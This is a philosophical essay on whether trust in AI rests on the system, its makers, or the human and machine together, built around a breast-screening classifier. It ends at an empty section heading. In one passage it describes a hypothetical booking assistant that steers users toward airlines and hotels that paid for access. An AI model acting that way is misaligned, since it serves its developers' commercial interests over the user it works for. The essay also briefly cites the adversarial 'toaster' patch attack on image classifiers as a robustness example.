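# Trust in AI systems: in the system, in its makers, or in the human and the system together

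## Trust, reliance and the possible objects of trust

Trust in artificial intelligence is a topic in epistemology (the theory of knowledge), ethics and the study of how people work with machines. The topic covers cases where someone believes or acts on an AI system's output, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a credit score, without being able to check it. Much of the dispute is about whom or what that person is trusting, which might be the machine, the people and institutions that built and tested it, or a competent user together with the machine. The answer affects whom one can blame after an error, what counts as a good reason to accept the output, and whether a system's greater accuracy gives a person any reason to believe it.

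### A flagged mammogram

Breast cancer screening can involve all the possible objects of trust. A woman has a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A classifier, here a program that has learned from past mammograms to score new ones for cancer risk, flags a spot in the image. The radiologist had examined the same image and seen nothing. The clinic offers the woman a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small tissue sample for testing, and she must decide whether to have it.

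This is close to current practice. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women through the German screening programme. A commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read it without seeing the score. A case went to a consensus conference if either radiologist found it suspicious or if the score was 10. By subtraction, 861 mammograms reached the conference on the software's score alone. The conference recalled 149 of these cases for further tests, and ten, or about one in fifteen, were cancer. A woman whose doctors are already proposing a biopsy has usually had extra imaging, so her risk is presumably higher. Still, most flags raised by the software alone are probably false alarms, and a few are cancers that two radiologists missed.

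If she agrees to the biopsy, she might be trusting any of several parties. One is the classifier that produced the flag. Another is the vendor that trained it, on data that outsiders can know only in outline, since Lehnen and colleagues note that the details of Transpara's training data are proprietary. She might also be trusting the regulators who allowed the program onto the market, or the hospital that installed it and set the score that counts as a flag. The hospital's part is easy to overlook. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 sites, where the incoming cases differed enough from the earlier data that staff had to reset the threshold. The same program can be a good guide at one hospital and a poor one at another, depending on whether anyone adjusts the threshold.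 Finally, she might be trusting the radiologist who advises her, or the radiologist and the classifier together. Together they can reach a judgement that neither the radiologist's first look nor the score would have produced, because the radiologist knows what the program tends to get right and goes back to the marked spot.

The patient and the radiologist also face different questions. The patient cannot read a mammogram, so she has to judge between two conflicting verdicts almost entirely on evidence about their sources, such as their records, their training and whether anybody gains from the procedure. The radiologist has his own reading and has to decide how much the flag should change it. He can look at the image again before deciding. He is also accountable for his advice, although the patient bears the consequences.

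### What trust adds to reliance

Philosophers usually analyse trust as a relation with three places, in which A trusts B to do X. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, adds a fourth place for the goal that makes X worth doing. The German results show why asking whether one trusts the classifier, without specifying X, is a badly formed question. Transpara flagged 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers, which often show up as a faint distortion rather than a lump, while the average radiologist caught 7. The program flagged 8 of 12 triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive, while the average radiologist caught 10. The numbers are small, and the second difference could easily be chance, but a radiologist could sensibly trust the program to find one kind of tumour and be more cautious about trusting it to find another.

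In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier makes the third place in the trust relation something the truster values: A trusts B with C, and B has limited discretion in looking after it. Her example of exceeding those limits is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. The babysitter may mean well, but has taken charge of more than the parents handed over. A radiologist who arranged a biopsy without the patient's agreement would overstep in the same way, even if the biopsy found a tumour.

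Baier's essay is best known for separating trust from reliance. To rely on something is to act or believe on the supposition that it will perform as expected, and people rely on many things they do not trust. After a poisoning scare, shoppers may keep buying food from the local shop because they expect the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They are relying on the poisoner's fear, but they do not trust the poisoner. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trust adds dependence on another's good will. Someone who trusts accepts that the other could do harm but does not expect it, and so risks betrayal rather than just disappointment.

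The distinction is fairly clear in the clinic. If the software's flag is a false alarm, the patient has had an unnecessary needle biopsy of her breast. She may be upset, but it would be odd for her to accuse the software of betraying her. If the radiologist signed off her image without opening it, he has betrayed her, even though the medical consequences might be the same.

Not everyone agrees that good will is what distinguishes trust from reliance, or that trust requires so much. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, arranges accounts of trust from thick to thin by how much moral or emotional weight they give the word. Baier's account is near the thick end. So is Karen Jones's, on which a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them to do something as a reason to do it. On a simple account at the thin end, trust is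 just reliance based on the belief that the other will do what one relies on them to do. Philip Nickel's version, which allows trust in machines, requires a belief that the thing is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it. C. Thi Nguyen identifies a form of trust that is an unquestioning attitude, like a climber's towards a rope.

Chen describes a thin account of trust that can be written as an inequality. Let *m* be the probability that A assigns to B's doing X, and let *n* be the probability A requires before taking the risk. A trusts B when *m* ≥ *n*. Chen also sets out the standard objection that people only rely on a machine, however high a threshold it meets, because nobody expects anything *of* a machine in the way they expect honesty of a doctor. Defenders of thin accounts can answer that only one kind of trust involves this expectation.

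Trust ranges from thick to thin. Thick trust is reliance on someone who can answer for what they do and can therefore betray the person relying on them. Thin trust is a settled willingness to rely on a person or thing without constant checking. Even thin trust is more than reliance. A radiologist who uses the classifier every day but anxiously rechecks each score relies on it to some extent without trusting it in either sense.

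### Believing what one cannot check

In the classic paper *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that even a careful person cannot do without trust and go by the evidence alone. He lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his own irregular heartbeat is of a particular kind. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence makes sense only after years of training.

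Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because someone who lacks the evidence for a claim *p* may have good reason to think that an expert has it. Suppose B is a patient, A is a radiologist and *p* is the proposition that there is a tumour. B has not examined the image and lacks the skill to do so. She could not judge the quality of A's examination, and might not follow A's reasons even if A explained them. Hardwig holds that her belief can be rational as long as she has good grounds for thinking that A has made the necessary inquiry. Otherwise, most of what people believe in a complex society would be irrational, and they would become more irrational as the society's knowledge grew. B cannot escape this dependence by checking up on A, because she would have to ask other doctors and would then depend on them.

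Experts are in the same position for most purposes. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors on the production of charmed particles. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups in different places then analysed the results. No single person could have done the experiment, and according to one participant, no single university could have either. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. Each author checks only part of the work, so the result depends on colleagues having done the rest competently and reported it honestly. In a later article, which Koskinen quotes, Hardwig called the trustworthiness of the members of such communities "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

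Hardwig, Almassi and Kappel agree that laypeople depend on experts, but Hardwig and Almassi disagree about whether a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence for what the expert says. Hardwig made the strong claim that they are not, since the case for a claim is no stronger after a layperson learns that an expert has made that case. Almassi rejects this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, and his seems the better position for the patient. News that a competent radiologist has found a tumour ought to raise her estimate that she has one, even though it adds nothing to what the radiologist already knew. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, uses the same cases to argue that believing on trust can justify a belief and even amount to knowledge.

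Hardwig also offers little comfort to a patient with conflicting medical opinions. He grants that finding the best expert can be an "excruciating" practical problem and insists only that she should not make her own diagnosis. If the best experts disagree, he thinks she should suspend belief or settle the matter on some admittedly nonrational basis. The woman with the flagged mammogram can suspend belief about the tumour, but she still has to decide what to do, since waiting is itself a choice. Hardwig does leave a layperson some grounds for refusing to defer, such as suspecting that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions make sense about a radiologist or a vendor but do not obviously apply to a classifier, which has no colleagues to protect. Whether a classifier can count as an expert at all is a separate dispute.

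### Opacity

Hardwig requires every chain of appeals to authority to end with someone who has the evidence. A chain that relies on a trained classifier may not meet this requirement if nobody can say how the classifier arrived at its score.

This condition is usually called opacity, and the standard definitions come from Humphreys (2008), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. An ordinary X-ray machine is opaque to the patient, but she could learn how it works, and someone at the manufacturer already understands it. Humphreys argued that most computer simulations, by contrast,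 run computations too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Koskinen extends the point to image classifiers that learn from data, which remain black boxes even to their developers.

In an example she recounts, Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, garish printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster, whatever the lighting or camera angle. They could describe the weakness in general terms, saying that the classifiers respond to the patch more strongly than to any real object, but why the attack worked so well is still not entirely clear. People learned of the fault by attacking the classifiers from outside.

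People also call commercial secrecy opacity, but it is a different problem, because a vendor could end it by publishing what it withholds, such as its training data. Even with every number inside the classifier published, a radiologist would still not be able to follow how it got from this image to a score of 10.

Human judgement is not fully transparent either. Koskinen grants that researchers' thinking is not fully open even to themselves, and the radiologist who saw nothing probably could not list what he attended to and what he skipped. He can, however, look again, give reasons, and take responsibility for them. People can also find out how well an opaque system performs. Lehnen and colleagues could count ten cancers among 149 recalls without following any of the system's computations. Humphreys mentions an old question about whether users of scientific instruments have to know what goes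 on inside them to know that the display is accurate. Opacity prevents people from justifying their reliance on a result by inspecting how it was produced, but they can still justify it by testing the system.

### Three questions and three views

Arguments about trust in AI often mix three questions: whether people feel trust, whether trust is the right concept, and whether reliance is justified. Koskinen separates the first question from the third, but the second also needs to be separated from both.

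Whether people feel trust is a question for psychologists and survey researchers. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of 1,534 people at a clinic for patients with breast symptoms, found that 66.1% would still prefer a radiologist to review their images even if AI proved more accurate. People's feelings can also differ from their conduct. In *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025) asked screening patients in Texas about a case very like the mammogram scene. Of those who answered, 92.6% said they would go for a diagnostic examination if only the AI raised an alarm, and 94.2% if only the radiologist did, a difference that could be chance. Yet 88.9% wanted a radiologist to review an AI's abnormal finding first, while 51.3% wanted an AI to review a radiologist's.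 Only about 15% of the clinic's patients took part, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Whether trust is the right concept for a person's attitude to software is a philosophical question that surveys can't settle. The answer depends on how thick a notion of trust one needs for a given purpose. A patient who wants to know whom she may hold to account needs a thick notion, but a thin one is enough for an engineer who wants to know when users stop monitoring a system.

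Whether relying on a system is justified depends on its record, how closely the present case resembles those in the record, and how much harm an error would do. A climber may feel betrayed when her rope snaps, whether or not she had good reason to use it. Someone who thinks that only persons can be trusted can consistently advise the patient to have the biopsy. A patient may be completely confident in the classifier at a hospital where nobody has reset the threshold.

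There are three competing views of who or what is trusted when people trust AI. On the first, the AI system itself can be trusted, at least in the sense of thin trust, when it performs a task well enough for people to stop checking it. On the second, people trust those who build, test, approve and install the system, including institutions, and merely rely on the system itself. On the third, the trustee is a hybrid agent made up of a person and an AI system, which count as one knower once the person has learned to use the system competently and critically.

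## Trusting the system itself

People who argue that we can trust an AI system itself need only thin trust. They claim that people settle into relying on a machine, that this settled state differs from mere reliance, and that the machine itself can deserve it. They do not have to claim that a classifier means well or can answer for its mistakes.

### The climber's rope

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, compares two rock climbers. The beginner knows that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, but halfway up the wall still can't stop worrying about the rope. The experienced climber gives it no thought and concentrates on the climb. Both rely on the rope with good reason, but Nguyen holds that only the experienced climber trusts it. In one training method, beginners repeatedly jump off from a little above their last anchor point until falling bores them. They already had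 evidence that the rope would hold, and the practice lets them stop thinking about the rope.

Nguyen defines trusting X to do P as having an attitude of not questioning that X will do P. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that X will do P, and to brush aside questions about whether to keep accepting it. He compares the attitude to a resolution, which would be useless if one reconsidered it at every small temptation. People have limited time and attention, so they have to treat some things as settled. A strong enough reason can still reopen the question, and the attitude comes in degrees. Distrust is an actively questioning attitude, like a walker's towards icy ground. A person can also be neutral, like the same walker on an ordinary hiking path, who neither looks for trouble nor ignores signs of it.

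Whether trust in a system is reasonable depends a lot on P, the claim the user accepts. In the German screening programme, a radiologist who took a flag raised by the software alone to mean cancer would nearly always have been wrong. A radiologist who takes it to mean that the image is worth another look accepts a much weaker claim, and could reasonably accept it without question. Rechecking the image is compatible with trusting the flag, because the flag is meant to prompt a second look.

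Nguyen agrees with Baier that feelings of betrayal are a sign of trust, but he argues that things can provoke them too. People feel betrayed by a failing memory or a shaking hand, though neither bore them good will. He suggests this is because they had built the memory or the hand into their own functioning. For the same reason, a collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying, while people react much more sharply when a car's steering suddenly fails. The steering example is not conclusive, because failing steering is also far more dangerous than a falling shelf. His example of a computer mouse that becomes erratic is better, since little is at stake. Nguyen does not claim that objects deserve moral criticism, so none of this amounts to thick trust, but it is some evidence that people's attitude to a thing can go beyond reliance.

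He also rejects the view that trust in a product is really trust in its maker. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope is not wondering about the manufacturer's intentions, because even a conscientious manufacturer's rope can wear out. Similarly, a radiologist can think highly of a software vendor but doubt that its program works with the hospital's new scanner.

### Trust with and without belief

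Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, give a more formal account, which also covers what people believe about a system. In their account, X relies on Y to perform an action in pursuit of a goal, within a given context. X has *simple trust* in Y if X is willing and plans to rely on Y without gathering or processing further information about whether Y can perform the action. X need not have any opinion of Y. For example, a tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to his hotel, when they share no language, may have only simple trust in the stranger.

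Y is trustworthy if it has properties that give X objective reasons to rely on it without further checks. X has *reflective trust* if X believes that Y is trustworthy. *Paradigmatic trust* is simple trust combined with this belief.

A person can have either the belief or the willingness without the other. A radiologist who has studied the evaluations and thinks the classifier needs no checking, but rechecks every score out of habit, has only reflective trust. A colleague who goes along with the scores because the clinic is busy, without having formed a view of them, has only simple trust. The same person can also trust one system in different ways for different goals. In an example from Ferrario and colleagues, a data scientist has paradigmatic trust in a system's predictions because she helped to build it, but only simple trust in its ability to serve the company's business goals, which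 she cannot judge.

They also hypothesize, but do not test, that some end users have simple trust, perhaps with a weak belief based on the company's brand. The screening patients whom Ozcan and colleagues surveyed in Texas do not fit this hypothesis well, since most wanted a radiologist to check an AI's abnormal finding.

Ferrario and colleagues hold that an analysis of trustworthiness should consider the chance of success, the benefit of success, the harm from failure and the effort of checking. They do not think a system needs a guarantee to be trustworthy. A simple inequality captures part of this. Suppose the system errs in a fraction *p* of cases, a check would catch a fraction *d* of the errors, an uncaught error does harm *H*, and a check takes effort *k*. Skipping the check makes sense only if *k* > *p* × *d* × *H*. A very accurate classifier may still be worth checking if its errors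 are serious and easy to catch. If checks would catch almost no errors, there is little point in checking, but there may also be little reason to rely on the system.

### Discretion and borrowed aims

Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, argues that clinicians trust an AI application when they give it discretionary authority over medical questions. The German programme gave its software this authority over one narrow question, whether a case should go to the consensus conference. The software had no authority to recall a woman for tests, just as Baier's babysitter had no authority to paint the nursery. An advantage of this account is that a hospital can say exactly how much authority it has given a program, and can increase or reduce it.

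Nickel, however, only partly supports the view that the system itself is the trustee. He wants to explain the commitments that developers take on when they invite clinicians' trust, and he sketches a version in which the developers exercise the discretionary authority through the application. His other account, based on the truster's belief that she is entitled to rely on a thing, allows more directly for trust in machines. It could explain why a patient has a legitimate complaint if the software fails at the job the hospital installed it to do, although she would still have to take the complaint to a person.

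Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional machines*, defend trust in medical AI against the charges that it is conceptually confused and that it is dangerous when the stakes are high. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several stances for predicting what a thing will do. One can go by its physics, by what its makers designed it to do, or by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance. People playing chess against a computer usually take this stance, expecting it to protect its queen although they know nothing about its code.

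Starke and colleagues use these stances to separate three aspects of trustworthiness, which *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes as reliability, competence and intentions. For a mammogram classifier, these are whether it works under the stated conditions, how well it finds cancers, and whether the aims its developers gave it are compatible with the user's. The aims matter in screening because a program set to miss as few cancers as possible will send more healthy women for tests than one set to avoid false alarms, and a patient could reasonably care which program is used.

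The word "intentions" may seem too strong for a setting that somebody chose. Chen uses a more modest term, derived intentionality, for the purposes that AI systems get from the people who design, install and use them. Derived intentionality is enough to say what a classifier is for, but it does not make the classifier care about the patient or, as critics of this view stress, respond to being trusted.

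### Relying on what nobody can follow

Even if people can trust a classifier, they may be wrong to do so. Computational reliabilism is an account of when people are justified in relying on an opaque system. Juan Durán proposed it with Formanek and has applied it to medicine with Karin Jongsma.

One argument for trusting the system itself starts from reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. The believer does not have to understand the process. People can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, even if they have no idea how vision works. If the same holds for computation, a radiologist could be justified in believing a classifier's score without following the calculation, provided that the classifier is reliable. A single score does not show whether the classifier is reliable, so the evidence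 has to come from elsewhere. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* summarises the position as offering four grounds for judging reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

Verification means checking that the program computes what its designers intended. For the classifier, it would rule out faults such as attaching a score to the wrong image. Validation means checking that the results match reality. Testers would compare the scores with biopsy results and later diagnoses to learn how often a high score goes with cancer among women like those in the test.

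In robustness analysis, testers change the conditions slightly and check whether the results hold. They might brighten an image, crop it, or compare scanners from different manufacturers. The printed patch that made classifiers label images as toasters showed an extreme lack of robustness, but smaller failures can matter too. In the German programme, a change in brightness that moved some images from a score of 9 to a score of 10 would change which women had a further review, even if the program's average accuracy stayed the same.

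The German results are part of the classifier's history. A useful history has to include failures, some of which take time to discover. Follow-up tests can reveal a false alarm, but staff may learn of a missed cancer only when the woman develops symptoms. A useful history also needs more than a few good results. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* warns against trusting a system because one recommendation happened to agree with the guidelines, and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, a program that suggested overly aggressive treatments for cancer patients.

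Expert knowledge is the hardest of these grounds to apply. Radiologists can judge whether the spots a classifier marks look like known forms of disease, and whether the test cases were suitable. But their agreement cannot be the standard for each image, because the software is most useful where it finds something they missed, as it did in the German programme.

No single ground for trust is enough, and a patient probably can't assess any of them. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* says she can rely on a regulator's approval if suitable trials support it. It also reasonably argues that trusting a good system for a bad reason is still a mistake. Someone who trusts an accurate program because it is convenient will probably trust an inaccurate one just as readily.

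One might object that the four grounds all depend on the testers' honesty and skill, and so lead back to trust in people. A defender can reply that evidence about a rope may also come from people but is still evidence about the rope. A more serious limit seems to be that the grounds may justify only reliance. To justify thin trust, they must meet a higher standard and show that the system is good enough for a user to stop checking it case by case.

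### Is it only reliance?

Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, accepts that medical AI can be reliable but denies that it can be trustworthy. On his view, a patient's trust morally obliges a clinician to do what she has entrusted to him. Mainz replies that medical AI can be trustworthy on at least one philosophical account of trust between agents. Chen adds that people now depend on AI systems for so much that "mere reliance" understates how exposed they are. He concedes that exposure is not enough for trust, since people are also exposed to tornadoes and do not resent them.

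Either side can get the answer it wants by choosing a suitable account of trust. One way forward is to ask which concept of trust would be most useful, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. Most philosophers of trust already agree that a concept of trust should do four things: distinguish trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational and how it makes cooperation possible, account for people's feelings when trust fails, and treat distrust as more than a lack of trust.

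Neither the thick nor the thin concept does best on all four. The thin concept separates the worried climber from the relaxed one, but it gives an odd result for Kant's neighbours. On Nguyen's account, they would have trusted him if they had stopped wondering whether he would appear, whereas Baier's point was that they only relied on him. The thick concept explains human cooperation better, because a person who knows what others are counting on her to do has a motive to do it. It also explains why the patient would feel betrayed by a radiologist who never opened her image. But trust between people often fails without anyone feeling betrayed. A lecturer whose student misses an online meeting is usually just annoyed. These milder failures involve surprise, as the failure of a trusted machine does.

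Distrust provides the best practical argument for the thin concept. If only agents can be objects of trust, then only agents can be objects of distrust, and the most anyone can do about a suspect machine is decline to rely on it, which is often impossible. Nguyen quotes a guide to trail running that warns runners not to trust wooden stiles and bridges. Runners still have to step on them, so the warning means that they should slow down and take care.

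A patient whose hospital already uses a classifier is in much the same position. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a patient from an ethnic minority who knows that an AI system was trained only on data from other populations, and who is justified in distrusting its diagnosis. She may have no other hospital to go to, but she can question the result, ask for a second opinion and warn other people.

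Critics worry that talk of trustworthy AI may carry over associations from trust between people, so that users become too accepting and companies escape blame for faults. Distrust also has associations that could help people resist technology that large companies have imposed on them. Which effect would be larger is an empirical question and hard to predict. A defender of thick trust could also speak of *wary reliance* on the machine and keep the word "distrust" for the vendor. So the argument shows that people need a way to describe relying on a machine they are suspicious of, but it doesn't quite show that they have to call it distrust.

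A more recent reply is that the objection misunderstands trust. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to argue that the most basic form of trust comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. On her account, this trust can be directed at objects, surroundings and one's own senses as well as at people, and it is not reliance with good will or commitment added. If she is right, we can literally trust a thing. But hinge trust is harder to extend to a classifier. Radiologists could form justified beliefs about mammograms long before they had the software, so they could ask for evidence about it before trusting it.

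### When conditions change

A system's past record is a guide to its future performance only if the system and its circumstances stay much the same, and with AI both often change. Ferrario and colleagues point out that developers retrain many models, in some cases with every new piece of data, so the same patient might get a different result on a different day. They think a program that learns is arguably less trustworthy than one that does not, unless people control the learning closely.

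The circumstances can change even if the program stays fixed, as happened when Google's mammography system moved to new sites and needed a new threshold. More evidence from the old sites would not have solved this. A hundred thousand readings at one hospital would give a precise estimate of the error rate there, but would not establish whether the rate is the same for other patients and scanners.

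Thin trust may make the problem worse, because people disposed to brush questions aside are less likely to notice a change. Nguyen recognises the danger that Google could change how its search engine works without users noticing, and that they would go on letting it direct their attention. He calls people technologically gullible if they are too quick to build new devices and services into their lives.

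A radiologist who changes jobs also brings a record from somewhere else, but she can notice that the new images look odd and tell someone, whereas many classifiers will return a score for any image they receive. A more promising approach is to limit what the trust covers. The definitions of Ferrario and colleagues include a context, so trust in a classifier with one scanner does not automatically extend to another, and someone has to test the classifier again after the switch. This works well for sudden changes, but staff could easily miss a gradual one, such as a slow shift in the ages of the women who attend.

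The best reply uses Nguyen's distinction between questioning a source in general and questioning what it delivers on a particular occasion. He imagines a researcher who studies failures of memory and worries about her own, but never doubts her memory of what she had for breakfast. A hospital could divide these two attitudes among its staff. Its radiologists could accept each of the classifier's flags as worth a second look, while other employees audit the results every month, compare them across groups of patients and retest the classifier after every update. In the terms of Ferrario and colleagues, the radiologists would have simple trust in the classifier and the hospital would not, because it would still be gathering information about the classifier. The radiologists would also be trusting the hospital, since their trust in the classifier is reasonable only while the hospital keeps up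 the audits.

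## Trusting the people and institutions behind the system

If a radiologist can reasonably accept a classifier's flags only while the hospital keeps auditing them, perhaps the radiologist is really trusting the hospital. On this view, trust belongs with whoever can explain the machine's errors, accept blame for them and put them right. When a classifier misses a tumour, its vendor and the hospital can do these things, but the classifier can't.

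### Ryan's argument

Ryan (2020) argues for this view in detail in *In AI We Trust*. He criticises the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 ethics guidelines applied the word "trustworthy" to AI technology as well as to the organisations and social systems around it. Ryan accepts the idea of trusting organisations, but he objects to applying the word to the technology.

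He starts with what the main philosophical accounts of trust have in common. If A trusts B to do X, then A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent, and is vulnerable if B fails. Ryan thinks AI can meet all these conditions. A patient can be confident in a classifier that is good at finding tumours, and she may come to harm if it misses one. The accounts disagree about whether B must be capable of betraying A, and about B's reasons for doing X. From there his argument runs roughly as follows:

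1. On the affective account, A trusts B to act out of good will towards A. An AI system feels nothing, so it has no good will, and A's dependence cannot move it.
2. On the normative account, A trusts B to do what B ought to do, and may blame B for falling short. An AI system cannot bear responsibility, so nobody can properly blame it.
3. On the rational account, A trusts B if A predicts from the evidence that B will do X. AI can meet this standard, but a prediction that ignores B's motives is only reliance.
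4. So people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and something that nobody can trust cannot be trustworthy.
5. Calling AI trustworthy also does harm, because it diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

Many defenders of trust in machines would accept the points about good will and blame, at least for a mammogram classifier. Ryan illustrates these points with Tavani's imagined example of a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light, although Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, since its programming left it no choice.

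The claim that prediction is only reliance is more controversial. Ryan supports it with Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Like Baier's shoppers, the staff rely on someone's fear. Ryan also cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may differ about whether to trust them. People also sign peace treaties with parties that have broken their word before, so trust does not require a good record.

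These examples show that trust between people involves more than prediction, but not that every kind of trust involves good will or obligation. Nguyen's thin trust is an unquestioning attitude, not a prediction, and it is not among Ryan's three accounts. Ryan's argument rules out thick trust in a classifier, but not thin trust.

The claim about diverted responsibility needs separate support, because it concerns the effects of a word. Ryan quotes Bryson, who argues that assigning responsibility to an artefact for what people designed it to do is a way of disavowing responsibility for the design. Bryson fairly describes a bad excuse, but whether talk of trustworthy AI leads anyone to make or accept it is an empirical question, and Ryan cites no study of it. The guidelines he criticises also call for mechanisms to ensure accountability for AI systems, so their writers evidently thought one could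 use the word and still hold people responsible.

Ryan also considers a compromise from Buechner and Tavani, who propose that people can trust a network of humans and machines, such as the one behind an eBay auction. Ryan replies that users trust the company to deal with fraud and merely rely on its website. Buechner and Tavani point out that an airline passenger who gets bad service can resent the airline without resenting any particular employee. Ryan argues that this example counts against their proposal, because if the resentment is towards the airline as a whole, there is no reason to single out its software as a further object of trust.

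This is persuasive about the software, but the airline has no feelings either. Ryan mentions two ways of understanding trust in organisations but does not choose between them. Either an organisation can itself have commitments to people, or trusting it is a complicated way of trusting its members. The normative account makes the first option fairly easy to accept, since a company can make promises and a court can hold it to them.

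### What trust is for

In *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), Pepijn Al reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people use trust for. Al builds on work by Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, who explain trust as a way of coping with dependence on others. Most plans need other people's help, and one person's unexpected decision can ruin a plan. Telling a trustworthy person "I'm counting on you" reduces this risk because, on Jones's account, it gives that person another reason to help.

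Trusting a machine does not make it perform better. In a short summary of the article, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al points out that expecting a car not to break down does not prevent a breakdown, and that YouTube's recommendations do not improve because a viewer trusts them. A mammogram classifier would give an image the same score whether or not the patient trusted it. But if she tells the radiologist that she is counting on him to look at the marked spot himself, he may well look more carefully.

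Al can therefore answer the objection that people obviously trust things other than humans. A dog can respond to its owner's trust, and so can a hospital's staff. He even holds that a hospital with perfect care is not trustworthy if its staff are indifferent to patients' trust. Ryan, however, groups dogs with computers and lifts, as things that can disappoint people but not betray them. The two disagree because responding to trust requires less than bearing moral responsibility. Nobody thinks a dog is morally responsible for tearing a sofa, but training can change what it does next time.

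The weaker requirement has the advantage of excluding the classifier without any theory of whether machines could have feelings, since the classifier receives only an image and no information about who depends on it. But the requirement also makes the argument depend on how a given system behaves. Al limits his claim to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. A conversational assistant might well respond differently to a user who writes that a great deal depends on the answer. Al could reply that a change in output is not the same as treating someone's dependence as a reason. He would then need to explain what treating something as a reason involves, which would move his argument closer to Ryan's.

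Al argues that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn will not change its next route, but blaming its developers might. He concludes that people should place their trust in developers and in the institutions and people who use their systems. His test, however, fits some of these parties better than others. A software vendor has probably never heard of the woman with the flagged mammogram, so her trust can hardly give it a reason to act, whereas the hospital and the radiologist know that she is depending on them.

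### What people trust a developer to do

Trusting a vendor, like trusting a classifier, means trusting it to do something in particular. A hospital needs the vendor to be competent enough to build a program that finds cancers and to know where it works badly. It also needs the vendor to report failures honestly, including those that nobody outside the company could discover. If something goes wrong, it needs the vendor to fix the fault, warn other hospitals and help anyone who was harmed. Trust in one of these respects does not justify trust in the others, because a skilled company may hide its failures and an honest start-up may lack the skill to find them.

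Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) use a related division in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, which is about assistants that plan and carry out tasks for a user. They all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, so their employer had a stake in the answer. They argue that users need competence and alignment, meaning a fit with the user's values and interests, from both the assistant and its developers. One of their examples is an assistant that books holidays and favours airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. The assistant may be very good at booking and do exactly what its developers want, but the user is wrong to assume that the developers want what she wants.

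Unlike Ryan, they also allow the word "trust" for the assistant, because people cannot be certain what it will do, though they agree that it cannot truly betray anyone. They also propose that users should have evidence at three levels, but almost all of it concerns what people and institutions do.

The first level is the design of the system. Developers should test it, study how people interpret its output, and monitor it after release. For a mammogram classifier, this might include checking that radiologists do not mistake a score of 10 for a diagnosis. Manzini and colleagues do not think such measures are enough. Large models can behave in ways that their developers did not expect, real use is more varied than any test, and no design feature can assure users that the company will handle their personal information properly.

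They therefore also want evidence about the organisation, such as a published plan for dealing with risks and a testing team independent of the people building the system. They recommend "verifiable claims", which are precise enough for someone to prove them false. For example, a vendor could claim that its classifier flags at least a given share of cancers, on named scanners and in women of a given age, rather than just that it is safe. Even so, companies have commercial goals that compete with users' interests and may have legitimate reasons for secrecy, and the AI industry has few settled standards. Manzini and colleagues also note the criticism that a company can improve its reputation at once by signing a voluntary commitment and often suffers little for breaking it.

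The third level is governance by outsiders, including regulators, standards bodies, auditors and civil society groups. Manzini and colleagues describe them as "custodians of public trust". They can check whether a company's internal monitoring is sound, hold the company to account and give users a way to seek redress.

Evidence of this kind also reduces the need for trust. According to Manzini and colleagues, the more evidence someone has about what another will do, the less she needs to trust them. They borrow the term "confidence" for assured reliance on norms and mechanisms. A patient may know nothing about a doctor's motives but rely on him because of licensing rules and the law.

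This creates a problem for anyone who agrees with Ryan that trust belongs with the makers. Suppose a vendor reports faults only because a regulator would otherwise fine it. Its customers are in the same position as the staff of Potter's sexist employer, and by Ryan's standard they are relying on the vendor rather than trusting it. Effective regulation would therefore reduce the trust he wanted to protect. A defender could accept this and say that patients mainly need someone who can answer for the system. A company that fears a fine can still explain an error and pay for the harm.

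### The responsibility gap

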